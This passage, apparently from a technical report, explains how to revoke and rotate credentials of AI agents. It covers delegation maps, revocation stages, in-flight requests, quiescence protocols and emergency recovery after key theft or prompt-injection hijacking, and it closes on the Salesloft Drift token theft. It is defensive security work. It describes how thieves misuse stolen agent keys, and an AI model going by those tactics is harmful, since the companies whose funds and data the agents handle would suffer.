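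With slow agents, limiting the number of times a token could be used was no better than expiry, because the tokens had only 20 ticks left when the company revoked them and each agent acted in about half of the ticks. In the third scenario, the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300, so no token could expire. Parakhin reports that limiting uses reduced unauthorized calls 184-fold compared with expiry in that scenario, but a shorter token lifetime would have made the difference much smaller.

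The figure of 6,000 calls is also based on a tick of one second and an attacker who can make 100 calls in that time. Deochake's five agents together made about four calls a second, because each had to wait for its language model. At that rate, one agent would make about 47 calls a minute. Parakhin's number fits a thief running a simple script with a copied token better than it fits a hijacked agent.

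A limit on a credential's uses works only if the verifier counts them and enforces the limit. In Parakhin's simulation, the agents keep count themselves and ask for new credentials when their uses run out, which a thief wouldn't do. If two services accept the same credential and each allows 50 uses, a thief gets 100 unless the services share a count.

If requesting a new credential takes as long as one call, a limit of 50 uses adds 2% to the time the agent spends on calls, and a limit of 10 adds 10%. The credential also needs an expiry date, or a thief could save the remaining uses for months. Parakhin points out that an attacker can choose the most harmful calls, so even ten uses of the payment key could cost the company $5,000.

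### When the status is unknown

A verifier that can't find out whether a credential is still valid has to either refuse it (failing closed) or accept it (failing open). Deochake argues for refusing, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm, and says that OAuth introspection fails open when the issuer is unreachable. But the verifier's owner can configure it to refuse in that case.

The better choice depends on what the credential permits and why the connection failed. Refusing payments for an hour has the same effect as suspending the payment key, so it too is justified only if the chance that a thief has the key is above about 0.4%. On an ordinary day that chance might be 0.1%, so a random network fault wouldn't justify refusing payments.

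However, an attacker may cause the fault so that a revoked key keeps working. If attackers cause even one outage in a hundred, the chance rises to about 1.1%, and the payment service should refuse. It can hold the orders until the connection returns, so the suppliers still get paid.

For price lookups, a short outage may do more harm than a few leaked prices, so the database could accept a key's last known status for ten minutes and then refuse requests. An attacker who cuts the connection would gain at most ten minutes beyond the usual delay.

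The purchasing agent makes so few payments that the payment service can check each one with the issuer. Five-minute tokens are probably enough for price lookups. Heartbeats would be worth the extra work mainly for services that often lose contact with the issuer but can still receive requests from agents.

| Method | Longest revocation delay | Load | Can the verifier work offline? | What happens when the network fails |
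|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an API key | Until every server updates its copy of the records | One lookup per request | Only with a copy of the records | Servers with old copies may accept the deleted key |
| Expiry | Time to cut off renewal plus the token's lifetime | One renewal per lifetime | Yes | Agents work until their tokens expire, then stop |
| Asking the issuer | Close to zero, or as long as the verifier reuses an answer | One query per request | No | The verifier must refuse or accept without knowing the status |
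| CRL | Until the verifier's list expires | One download per list | Until the list expires | A revoked certificate works until then, and the verifier must then choose |
| OCSP | Until the stored answer expires | One query per certificate, repeated when the answer expires | Until the answer expires | The same as for a CRL |
| Status list | Time until the next list plus the time verifiers keep a copy | One small download for many tokens | Until the copy expires | The same as for a CRL |
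| Cutoff time | Until the message arrives, or the old tokens expire | One message per verifier | Yes, after the message arrives | Verifiers that miss the message accept old tokens until they expire |
| Pushed events | Usually seconds, but until the token expires if the message is lost | One message per verifier for each event | No new events arrive | The verifier may not notice that it is missing revocations |
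| Heartbeats | *W* + Δ + ε, for example 41 seconds | One small message per agent every few seconds | Yes | Agents that stop receiving heartbeats lose access, including legitimate ones |
| Limited uses | No fixed time, but at most the remaining uses | One renewal each time the uses run out | Yes, if it keeps the count itself | Agents work until their uses run out, then stop |

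## Revoking delegated authority and work already under way

Suppose the purchasing company also has a budgeting agent, which forecasts spending and uses the same price-comparison sub-agent as the purchasing agent. The price-comparison agent uses a fourth agent, run by a freight company, to find out what delivery would cost. The purchasing company now decides that its purchasing agent should no longer use the price-comparison agent, and it has to work out which agents lose their authority as a result.

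One common method is a cascade, which revokes the sub-agent and everything below it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems with many agents, has the control system mark all descendants of a revoked delegation invalid. In this example, a cascade would stop the price-comparison agent and the freight agent, although the budgeting agent still needs both and still has permission to use them.

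The company could instead revoke only the agents in its own records, but it would then miss some that should lose their authority. If only the purchasing agent employs the price-comparison agent, the freight agent should lose its authority too, but it keeps working because it appears in the freight company's records.

### VERA's rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that avoids both errors. They draw the delegations as a map with an arrow from each agent to every agent it employs. The map starts from one or more roots, meaning people or organizations whose authority doesn't come from an agent. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. Withdrawing a delegation therefore removes exactly the agents whose every path used it:

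agents that lose authority = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

*G* is the map, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, reach is the set of agents that someone can get to from a root, and the backslash means "except for". A program can compute this in three steps:

1. It starts at the roots, follows every arrow, and lists the agents it reaches.
2. It deletes the withdrawn arrow and makes the list again.
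3. The agents on the first list but not on the second lose their authority.

In the example, the company is the root. It delegates to the purchasing and budgeting agents. Both of them delegate to the price-comparison agent, which delegates to the freight agent.

| Withdrawn delegation | VERA's rule removes | A cascade removes | A cascade within the company removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to price-comparison agent | None | Price-comparison and freight agents | Price-comparison agent |
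| Budgeting agent to price-comparison agent | None | Price-comparison and freight agents | Price-comparison agent |
| Both of these at once | Price-comparison and freight agents | Price-comparison and freight agents | Price-comparison agent |
| Company to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent | Purchasing, price-comparison and freight agents | Purchasing and price-comparison agents |

The third row shows why a system can't always handle revocations separately. Withdrawing either delegation alone removes no agents, because the other still supports the price-comparison agent. A program that checks each revocation against the original map and combines the results will therefore remove no agents, even though both delegations have been withdrawn. The program has to delete all the withdrawn arrows before it makes the second list, or at least update the map after each revocation.

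This matters most in an emergency, when a company withdraws many delegations at once. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40,000 groups of two to four delegations on 200 random maps. Adding up the results for each delegation separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

The system also has to apply the rule separately to each permission. If the purchasing agent granted access to prices and delivery dates, and the budgeting agent granted access only to prices, then revoking the purchasing agent's grant should leave the price-comparison agent with access to prices but not delivery dates. A system that records only whether the agent "survives" would let it keep both.

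VERA covers only authority for which one delegation path is enough. If two managers must both approve a delegation, the agent should lose its authority as soon as either withdraws, but VERA's rule would let it continue.

### How another company can check the result

The freight company has no reason to accept the purchasing company's word that an agent has lost its authority, and it may not have the whole map. VERA therefore sends a proof with the revocation. The company that runs the delegating agent signs each delegation, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs a list of all the delegations its agent has accepted. The proof then has two parts:

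- For each agent that keeps its authority, it contains one unbroken path of signed delegations from a root.
- For each agent that loses its authority, it contains the complete signed list of delegations that the agent has accepted. Every delegation on the list must be withdrawn or come from another agent that loses its authority.

In the third row of the table, the price-comparison agent's list has two delegations, both withdrawn. The freight agent's list has one delegation, from the price-comparison agent, which has just lost its authority. A signed roster of all the agents prevents anyone from leaving an agent out of the proof.

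Without the complete lists, a dishonest company could omit one of an agent's delegations and make the agent look cut off while it still works. The lists don't help if the company that runs the agent signs a false list, a case that Liu and colleagues exclude.

On a map of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds and checking the proof took almost half a second. A verifier does this once for each revocation, so the delay doesn't affect ordinary requests.

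### Tests on agent workflows

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building workflows from several agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, recorded the resulting 500 traces, and replayed them with various delegations withdrawn. In 320 cases, the agent that lost a delegation still had another one. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, whereas a cascade always revoked it.

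These numbers follow almost directly from the definitions, because a cascade always revokes the agent below the withdrawn delegation. They confirm that the software applies the rule to records from a real framework. The 20 repetitions add little evidence, because the workflows produced the same map each time.

The simpler methods often failed in the replay of 1,960 withdrawals. A cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade confined to one organization did so in 49%. The confined cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent outside that organization should have lost its authority. But Liu and colleagues chose the workflows, so these percentages may not hold for other companies. They also extracted 47 maps from the code of 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the maps contained an agent with more than one parent. Shared agents therefore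 seem fairly common, though a map of a program's code doesn't record who delegated what.

### Why a stolen key ends every delegation

VERA's rule fits when a company changes its mind about one delegation, but it is the wrong response when a thief has copied an agent's key. If a thief has the price-comparison agent's key and the company withdraws only the delegation from the purchasing agent, the thief can still read prices with the authority that came from the budgeting agent.

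The company has to revoke the whole agent by withdrawing every delegation to it at once. It should also withdraw the delegations that the agent made to others, because the thief may have signed some of them. The freight agent can continue under a separate delegation if it has one directly from the company. In the LangGraph replay, revoking the whole agent preserved none of the 320 shared agents, which is a fault in an ordinary withdrawal but is what the company wants after a theft.

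The same goes for an agent that an attacker has hijacked through prompt injection. The budgeting agent loses its price comparisons for a while, and the company can later give it a clean copy of the agent that made them.

The company also needs a rule for what happens to the old delegations if the revoked agent gets its authority back. Some systems delete them, while others keep them on record so that they take effect again. After a theft, the second method would restore the authority of any sub-agent the thief created.

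### Keeping a record of who granted what

To apply VERA's rule, the company needs the whole map of delegations. Many systems keep only a list of who has access now, and *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a list isn't enough. In its example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organization then revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must not run if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may run if the organization had also given the agent its own grant. The access list before the revocation is the same in both cases, so the company can't use it to decide whether the export may run.

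The number of histories consistent with one such record grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents, even a complete record of which agents can reach which others is compatible with at least 2⁴⁵ different sets of grants, each of which would require a different decision after some future revocation. Storing the grants themselves takes little space, though. There are at most *N*² possible grants among *N* agents and a root, so one bit for each takes about 125 kilobytes per permission for 1,000 agents.

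Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They built 16 pairs of cases with the same current access but opposite correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both cases right. Four models that worked from a shortened event log got at most two pairs right. When a trusted program also gave them the decision, they got 15 or 16. The low scores don't prove that the models reason badly, because the shortened log may have left out the grant that mattered. But the results suggest that a program with the full record should make the decision, and that nobody should rely on an agent's memory of who authorized it.

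### Six stages of a revocation

Once the company has worked out which agents to revoke, it has to get the decision to every verifier. With pushed events, the receiver confirms that each notice has arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, two of whom also worked on VERA, argue that this confirmation doesn't show that the revocation has worked. In a larger system, the receiver often passes the notice on to several gateways, which are the verifiers that stand in front of the agents' tools. They divide the process into six stages:

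| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked the notice and stored it permanently |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No action under the revoked authority has taken effect at any gateway during a stated period |

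Evidence up to C3 can't prove that a revocation is complete. Suppose a receiver has stored a revocation notice for the purchasing agent. In one case, it passes the notice to every gateway, and they all refuse the agent. In another, the connection to one gateway fails, and the agent keeps using the tool behind it. The records from C0 to C3 are identical in both cases, so no program that reads only those records can tell them apart. Such a program would either wrongly report that the revocation is complete in the second case or fail to confirm that it is complete in the first.

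C4 is much better evidence, but Liu and colleagues also require C5, which someone has to measure at the tool itself, for example by looking for new files or database rows. Their monitoring program marks a revocation complete only for a fixed list of gateways, set of requests and period. If an action gets through, a receipt that arrives later doesn't change the verdict.

They compared this with simpler rules on eight test cases, only one of which was truly complete. All eight counted as complete under a rule that stopped at C3, six under a rule that stopped at C4, and only the right one under the full rule. They wrote both the definition and the test cases, so the full rule's perfect score was to be expected.

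### An experiment on 16 machines

Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines to show the gap between C3 and C4 in a working system. Keycloak, an open-source login system, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways. Two services sat behind the gateways, one that wrote files and one that wrote database rows. The researchers ran 30 rounds, each with a normal, a fault and a recovery phase. In each phase, they revoked a session and then sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused.

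In the normal phase, the gateways refused every request. In the fault phase, a firewall rule on the second receiver blocked only its messages to its own four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the delivery looked successful. But its gateways accepted all 112 requests they received, and all 112 took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, the gateways again refused every request. A repeat on a second set of 16 machines gave the same totals.

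The researchers assigned 112 of the 225 requests (49.78%) to the second receiver's gateways in advance, so the result could only be about half and doesn't estimate how often revocations fail. The experiment shows what happens once a receiver loses contact with its gateways, but not how often that happens in practice.

Resending unacknowledged notices wouldn't have repaired this fault, because the receiver had acknowledged every one. In a related test, a receiver couldn't fetch an acknowledged notice a second time, because Keycloak no longer listed it as pending. A company that wants automatic retries should therefore base them on missing receipts from the gateways.

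### A test with a live agent

The requests in that experiment came from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own actions, taken unchanged from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use tools. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. In each run, the researchers revoked the agent's session after its first request but before it received the result, then let the agent continue.

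| | Normal delivery | Fault after the receiver stored the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further requests | 17 | 18 |
| Further requests | 31 | 344 |
| Requests that the gateway allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or the database | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer requests under normal delivery because it usually gave up soon after a refusal, so the two columns don't compare the same behavior. The agent also completed only 4 of 60 tasks in the whole test, which included runs without a revocation. It still made 145 changes with authority that the company's records would have shown as revoked.

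Two of the researchers' other hypotheses failed. They had combined pushed notices with a second route for repairing missed ones. In a simulation where an operator suppressed 20% of the notices, this combination allowed fewer than one unauthorized request per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways regularly checked a log. But at 50% suppression it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 they had set beforehand. They had also expected allocating protection according to risk to reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything equally, but it did slightly worse on the MCPMark tasks.

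The purchasing company can use the six stages without building the monitor. It needs a list of every gateway that accepts the agent's credentials and a receipt from each. It could then use the revoked credential to send one harmless request through every gateway, such as a payment of one cent to the company's own account. If a gateway accepts the request, the revocation isn't complete. Neither the receipts nor the tests will reveal a gateway that is missing from the list, and that gateway may still accept the credential.

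### Requests that have already passed the check

Even after every gateway has applied a revocation, an earlier request may still be being processed. Suppose the payment service checks an order at 10:00:00 and finds the key valid. The company revokes the key at 10:00:01, and the service sends the money at 10:00:02 without checking again.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced this failure in Kafka, a widely used system for storing streams of messages on several servers. He paused a write request just after a server had authorized it, then revoked the permission. Every server applied the revocation and the system reported success. When he let the request continue, Kafka still wrote the message.

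His remedy is a gate that reports a revocation as complete only after it has blocked new uses of the permission and the requests that had already passed the check have finished. The earlier request may still take effect, but only before the company is told that the permission has ended. In a test on a fixed set of Kafka servers, the gate closed this gap for simple writes without delaying unrelated requests.

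Waiting is acceptable for a short write. For a payment, the company would probably prefer the service to check the key again just before sending the money. This second check stops the order at 10:00:02, but only the payment service can add it.

Some approvals also need to be tied to exactly what a person approved. Santos-Grueiro found that GitHub's MCP server let an agent merge a proposed code change without naming the version someone had reviewed. If the author altered the change after the review, the agent could merge the altered version. GitHub's ordinary interface lets the caller specify the expected version, so it can reject the merge in that case.

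### Jobs, reservations and tokens that remain

The remaining work may last for days. On Friday afternoon, the company shuts down the purchasing agent and revokes its keys. Earlier that day, the agent had left several things behind:

| What remains | Why revoking the agent's keys may not stop it |
|---|---|
| A job in a queue that pays three invoices on Monday | The queue accepted the job on Friday and starts it with its own login |
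| A reservation for 500 boxes of paper | The supplier turns it into an order on Sunday without asking for a credential again |
| The price-comparison agent's token | It is a separate credential with its own expiry date |
| A price lookup that the budgeting agent also needs | It should continue, but no longer on the purchasing agent's authority |

Within a minute or so, heartbeat credentials would stop the agent from making new requests, but they wouldn't recall a job that the queue has already accepted. Cancelling the task may not stop the job either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the main protocols for agents' tasks treat cancellation as a request, and a reply that confirms it doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Nor does an empty queue, since Santos-Grueiro found that NATS, a messaging system, can report no stored or pending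 messages while a program is still acting on one it has already received.

Zhu and Wang define a stricter goal called root-scoped quiescence. It is reached when one particular source of authority can no longer cause any new action, and the company can account for every action that got through before that point. The agents can keep running as long as they act on somebody else's authority.

### The cut and the barriers

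In Zhu and Wang's design, each grant of authority has a number, and every job, token and message carries the number of the grant it depends on. Suppose the purchasing agent works under grant 7. The shutdown has five steps:

1. **The cut.** The company's central record retires grant 7 in a single operation. Nobody can create new tokens or delegations under it from then on. The same operation fixes the list of providers to contact and the list of messages that agents have already sent under grant 7.
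2. **The barriers.** Each provider, such as the payment service or the supplier, learns of the cut and writes a barrier into its own log. It refuses anything under grant 7 that arrives after the barrier.
3. **The leftovers.** Each provider lists the jobs, reservations and tokens that depend on grant 7. It ends them, or shows that they can't cause any further action, or moves them to another valid grant.
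4. **The messages in transit.** The company matches every message on its list with a record that someone accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **The verdict.** A separate program checks the evidence from all the providers.

The cut and the barriers can't happen at the same moment, because the providers are separate systems. If the company makes the cut at 10:00 and the payment service installs its barrier at 10:03, an order from 10:01 may still go through. The payment service must then issue a receipt that identifies the order and shows that it came before the barrier. The company can't get the money back this way, but it knows which payment to ask the bank about. Each provider compares an order only with the barrier in its own log, which avoids a weakness of cutoff times, the need to compare clocks between systems.

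The third step protects shared work. The budgeting agent's lookup can continue if it moves to that agent's own grant, say grant 12. The provider must check that grant 12 is still valid and covers exactly the same lookup. Changing the lookup's label from 7 to 12 without this check would keep the purchasing agent's authority in effect after it was revoked.

This also covers the case VERA leaves out. If either of two grants is enough for a job, the job can move from one to the other. If the job needs both grants because two managers have to approve it, retiring either grant ends the job.

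Matching messages is necessary because two providers can both give accurate reports and still miss a job in transit between them. After the queue sends a payment job, it reports that it has nothing left, while the payment service reports that it has received nothing because the job hasn't arrived yet. Each message therefore has its own number. If the queue sent messages 41, 42 and 43, and the payment service accepted 41 and refused 42, message 43 is still unaccounted for. Comparing totals wouldn't be as safe, since a duplicate of 41 could make up for the missing 43.

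### The three verdicts

The checking program can return three verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every provider has a barrier, and the evidence accounts for all leftovers and messages | Rely on the old grant being finished |
| Not-Quiescent | The evidence shows something that can still act, such as the Monday payment job | End that item or move it to another grant |
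| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing specific is known to be active | Get the evidence, or isolate the provider |

Waiting doesn't change the second or third verdict to the first. If the supplier hasn't replied after a week, the verdict is still Indeterminate. This is stricter than ordinary practice, where staff may close an incident if nothing has happened for a few days.

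Zhu and Wang prove that the first verdict is never wrong if their assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the list of providers is complete and every action passes through a barrier. If the purchasing agent has registered with a supplier missing from the list, the proof doesn't apply to orders placed there.

### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang built a single-computer version of the protocol and tested it in 17 situations. In the central tests, a program scheduled an action before the shutdown and tried to carry it out afterward.

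| Situation | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The controller only cancels the task | 2 | The late action takes effect |
| Cut without a barrier | 1 | The late action takes effect, Not-Quiescent |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | The system refuses the late action, Quiescent |
| Cut and barrier, followed by a restart or an attempt from a program with outdated records | 2 | The system refuses the late action, Quiescent |
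| Shared work moves to another grant | 1 | The work continues, Quiescent |
| Two actions get through before the barrier | 1 | Both have receipts, Quiescent |
| Unfinished work or a message in transit | 2 | Not-Quiescent |
| A provider without evidence, or a missing barrier | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Improper requests, such as using one of two required approvals | 4 | The system rejects them |

All 17 results matched what Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. The first three rows are the most useful because the late action was the same in each, and only the barrier stopped it. If a company retires a grant in its own records but doesn't get each provider to enforce the change, it stops new delegations but not the work already scheduled.

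A second program, which shared no code with the first, checked the records of all 17 tests and confirmed the results. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error. But no real provider took part. The "payment service" in these tests is a local program that does what the design requires, so the tests show that the design works as specified, but not whether real services can support it.

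### Providers that give no evidence

Many of the services that a purchasing agent uses have no barrier, no list of pending work and no way to confirm that a job has ended. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can determine whether work has finished at such a provider. Suppose a supplier's system gives the company no information about scheduled orders. The company would receive the same information whether the system had no orders scheduled or was due to place one on Sunday. Any method that declared the work finished in the first case would wrongly do so in the second, so the only safe verdict is Indeterminate.

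Before it gives the agent access, the company can ask whether a provider lists pending orders and lets the customer cancel them, and whether reservations expire after a fixed time. If a supplier drops unconfirmed reservations after 48 hours, the company knows when the risk from them ends, as long as it can trust the supplier to enforce the limit.

When a provider offers none of this, the company can add a check at a step it does control, such as having the payment service hold any payment to that supplier until a person approves it. The Sunday order may still arrive, and the company may have to dispute the delivery, but no payment will go out on the agent's old authority.

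The company should also keep a list of everything the agent schedules or reserves, and store it where the agent can't change it. On Friday afternoon, one person could then use the list to call the supplier, cancel the reservation and remove the Monday job from the queue. For a single purchasing agent with a few providers, keeping such a list is probably more realistic than Zhu and Wang's full protocol, which needs every provider to cooperate.

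## Replacing keys, restoring the agent and retiring it

After the purchasing company revokes its agent's keys, it still has invoices to pay, so it needs new keys and an agent it can trust with them. Replacing a key is called rotation, and it happens either on a schedule or after a compromise. In a scheduled rotation, the old key should keep working for a while, but after a theft it has to stop working before the company creates the new one.

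### Scheduled rotation

The worst key compromise is one that nobody detects, as NIST puts it in its draft recommendation. Scheduled rotation limits the harm from such a theft because the stolen copy eventually stops working. For the payment key, it could have four steps:

1. The agent's keystore generates a new key pair. An administrator registers the public half with the payment service, which now accepts both keys.
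2. Once every server at the payment service has the new public key, the agent starts signing with the new private key.
3. The company watches the payment log until no more orders arrive with the old signature.
4. The company revokes the old key.

The period when both keys work prevents an outage. It has to last at least as long as

time for the last server to get the new key + time for the last program to switch + longest time a signed order can wait

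If these are ten minutes, one hour and 24 hours, the old key has to stay valid for a little over 25 hours, and two days would leave a margin. While both keys are valid, the payment service should apply the $5,000 daily limit per agent. If it applies the limit per key, the agent can spend $10,000 a day until the company revokes the old key.

If the key is replaced every 30 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average, plus the overlap, assuming the thief can't copy the next key too. A thief who still has access to the agent's machine gets each new key when the agent does, so rotation alone would not have removed METR's attacker, who had added a login key to the server.

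Rotation should change an agent's key without changing its identity, so that permissions and log entries from before and after still refer to the same agent. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a central registry, which signs a card for each agent that ties its public key to its developer, code, operator and the place where it runs. During a rotation, the agent's machine generates a new key pair, the registry revokes the old card and issues a replacement with the same four details, and all active sessions end.

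The old and new keys are never valid at the same time in this procedure, so even a routine rotation interrupts the agent's work. Revocation also cascades to sub-agents, so the rules, taken literally, would stop the price-comparison sub-agent whenever the purchasing agent got a new key. The registry could avoid this by treating replacement differently from revocation. *InterSAGE* describes an architecture and leaves performance tests to later papers, so it includes no measurements of how long a rotation takes.

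### Emergency rotation

After a theft, an overlap helps the thief. If the company left the stolen payment key valid for two more days to avoid an outage, the thief could take another $5,000 on each calendar day. The company should accept the outage and replace the key in this order:

1. **Stop renewal and issuance.** Otherwise the thief can use the stolen key to get a new credential while the company is revoking the old ones.
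2. **Revoke the stolen credentials.** Those that can move money or create other credentials come first, because they do the most harm per minute.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The company copies the machine's memory and disk and exports the logs. This waits until after revocation because it can take hours, but it has to happen before anyone wipes the machine. Disconnecting the machine from the network is better than switching it off, which erases its memory.
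4. **Find every credential the key could read or create.** Each one may give the thief another way in, so the company revokes these too.
5. **Rebuild the agent's environment.** The company starts from a clean copy of the software and closes the hole through which the attacker got in.
6. **Issue new keys through a channel that the old key can't authenticate.** If the old key is enough to request a new one, the thief can request it.
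7. **Confirm that verifiers refuse the old credentials.** The company will have tested this after revoking them, but restoring a configuration file or a database during the rebuild can make an old key valid again.
8. **Review what happened during the exposure.** The company looks for payments to reverse, altered records to correct and people to warn.

Some of this work can overlap. For example, one person can copy the logs while another searches for more credentials. The strict requirements are that renewal stops no later than revocation and that the rebuild comes before the new keys.

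NIST's draft requires organizations to write down a recovery plan and keep it easily accessible. The plan should include whom to notify and what to tell them, who will do the work, how to get new keys and where every existing key is. For an agent's owner, the list of key locations is probably the hardest part to write during an incident and the easiest to prepare beforehand.

### What happens if the new keys come first

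Suppose malware on the purchasing agent's machine has copied the payment key, and the company finds out at 10:00 on Tuesday. A team under pressure may want to restore payments immediately and clean up the machine later.

| Time | New key first | Rebuild first |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The company revokes the payment key | The company revokes the payment key |
| 10:30 | It puts a new key on the same machine | It sets up a clean machine, and staff pay urgent invoices by hand |
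| 10:31 | The malware copies the new key | The thief has only the old key |
| 15:00 | The company rebuilds the machine and keeps the new key | The company puts a new key on the clean machine |
| Wednesday | The thief can take another $5,000 | The payment service refuses the thief's orders |

The company does the same work in both columns, and the machine is clean by Tuesday afternoon. But if the company issues the new key before cleaning the machine, the thief has a working copy of a key that the company believes is safe. The team may have closed the incident before anyone notices the next theft.

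The order matters even if the new key is in a hardware keystore, because the malware could still use the key to sign. After a prompt injection, the rebuild also has to remove the attacker's text from the mailbox and any memory file where the agent saved it.

### Recovery of the purchasing agent

Suppose the malware arrived at 15:00 on Monday, before the company had moved its keys out of the environment file. The thief then has all of the agent's credentials, but the security team holds the revocation key on another machine.

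| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Stop renewal and issuance | The issuer refuses the identity key and any refresh token |
| Revoke | The payment key goes first, then the database key, mailbox token, sub-agent's token, model key and log key |
| Preserve the evidence | Staff disconnect the machine, copy it and export the logs of the issuer, bank, mail service and database |
| Find further credentials | Staff list the tokens that the issuer created since Monday and search the mailbox and database for passwords and keys |
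| Rebuild | Staff install the agent on a new machine and leave out files saved after 15:00 on Monday |
| Issue new keys | An administrator registers the new machine's public keys and puts new API keys in a broker |
| Confirm | Staff try each old credential at every gateway |
| Review | Staff compare every payment and change of bank details since Monday with the original invoices |

The company has to list what each stolen credential could open, then do the same for any credentials it finds there, until it finds no new ones. For example, a thief who can read the agent's mailbox can ask a supplier's website to reset the agent's password and then open the reset link in the email. That website account may contain a stored payment card or an API key.

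The company also needs to check the list of keys that verifiers trust. NIST counts it as a compromise when someone substitutes one key for another or changes the record of whose key it is. An attacker who registered their own public key under the purchasing agent's name would keep access after the company replaced every key it knew about.

The company can test the channel for new keys by asking whether someone with only the old credentials could complete the process. Accepting a renewal request signed with the old identity key fails this test, and so does emailing the new database key to the purchasing mailbox. Having an administrator log in with their own passkey and register the new machine's key passes it.

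Staff can't rely on the agent's activity log for the review, because the thief had the log key and could have forged entries since Monday. The bank and the issuer keep their own records, which the thief couldn't sign. The exposure ran past midnight, so the thief may have taken up to $10,000. Staff should check payments first, because a bank may still be able to recall a recent one.

### Old invoices and old signatures

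The company still needs the stolen invoice decryption key to read old invoices. It can move the key to an isolated machine, decrypt the archive there and encrypt it again with a new key. This protects the archive from anyone who copies it later, but it doesn't protect the invoices the thief already has.

Signatures raise a different problem. A thief with the payment key can write any date into a forged order, so an order dated last month may be an hour old. A cryptographic timestamp from an independent service can settle the question:

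1. When the agent signs an order, it sends a fingerprint of the signed order to a timestamp service.
2. The service adds the current time, signs both with its own key and sends back the result.
3. After a theft, the company accepts old orders whose timestamps are earlier than the compromise and investigates the rest.

The thief can't get a timestamp for last month, because the service always uses the current time. To save effort, the agent could send the service one fingerprint of its whole log each evening, which would show that every entry existed by then.

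In the example, the company can trust an order with a timestamp from 11:00 on Monday. It has to check an order with a timestamp from 16:00, and also an order dated 11:00 that has no timestamp or other independent record. If the company isn't sure when the malware arrived, it should assume it arrived at the earliest time the evidence allows.

NIST warns that after a compromise, the value of the old signatures depends entirely on these other protections. If the company ran the timestamp service on the agent's machine, the thief could have forged the timestamps as well. An order is also weak evidence if only its recipient kept a copy, because the recipient may have obtained the stolen key and altered the order.

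### A stolen root key

The procedure above relies on a credential that ranks above the stolen one. The issuer can certify a new identity key, and the directors can certify a new issuing key, but no credential ranks above the root. Because the company requires signatures from two of its three root keys, the directors can replace one stolen root key, but a thief with two can sign anything the directors can.

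A verifier can safely obey a message that revokes the old root keys, even when the message is signed with those same keys. If the directors sent it, the verifier should obey it, and if a thief sent it, the keys are no longer safe. But a signature from the old keys isn't enough for the verifier to accept a new root, because a thief could sign a message naming their own. Fedora had this problem when it replaced its signing key in 2008.

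Everyone who relies on the root therefore has to install a new one through another channel. NIST says this usually involves expensive physical procedures, which may justify elaborate precautions against losing the root key. If the purchasing company has 40 verifiers, and an administrator needs 15 minutes to install and check the new root on each, the work takes ten hours. The administrator should start with the payment service. The directors then have to certify a new issuing key and new revocation keys, and the issuer has to replace every agent's certificate.

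For systems that belong to suppliers or the bank, the company also needs a contact who can confirm the new root by telephone. The list of contacts shouldn't exist only in a system whose login depends on the old root.

### Pre-rotation

Pre-rotation lets an owner choose the replacement for a key before anyone has stolen the current one. KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), an open design for identifiers that don't need a central issuer, works this way:

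1. The company generates two key pairs. It publishes public key 1 and a fingerprint (a hash) of public key 2, and puts private key 2 in a safe.
2. The agent signs its messages with private key 1.
3. To replace key 1, the company publishes public key 2 and a fingerprint of a new public key 3. It signs this announcement with private key 2.
4. Each verifier calculates the fingerprint of public key 2, compares it with the one published at the start and checks the signature. If both are correct, it trusts key 2 and refuses key 1.

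A thief with private key 1 can sign messages as the agent but can't replace the key, because the new key must match the published fingerprint. Publishing a fingerprint instead of public key 2 keeps that key hidden until the company needs it, which would help if someone found a way to calculate private keys from public ones.

Pre-rotation doesn't undo anything the thief signed before the replacement. If the company stored both private keys in one file, a thief who has the file can make the announcement first and lock the company out of its own identity. If the company loses private key 2, it can't replace key 1 at all. A verifier that hasn't received the announcement will keep accepting key 1, as with any other revocation. The same thief might also show different verifiers different histories. KERI addresses this with witnesses, independent servers that keep copies of the announcements so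 that others can notice a conflict.

Pre-rotation also doesn't help with a hijacked agent, which would misuse key 2 as readily as key 1. It is most useful for a root key. If verifiers support pre-rotation and the directors store the next keys separately from the current one, the directors can replace a stolen root key without visiting 40 machines.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, an online service for sales and support records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. In 2025, an attacker stole the tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies.

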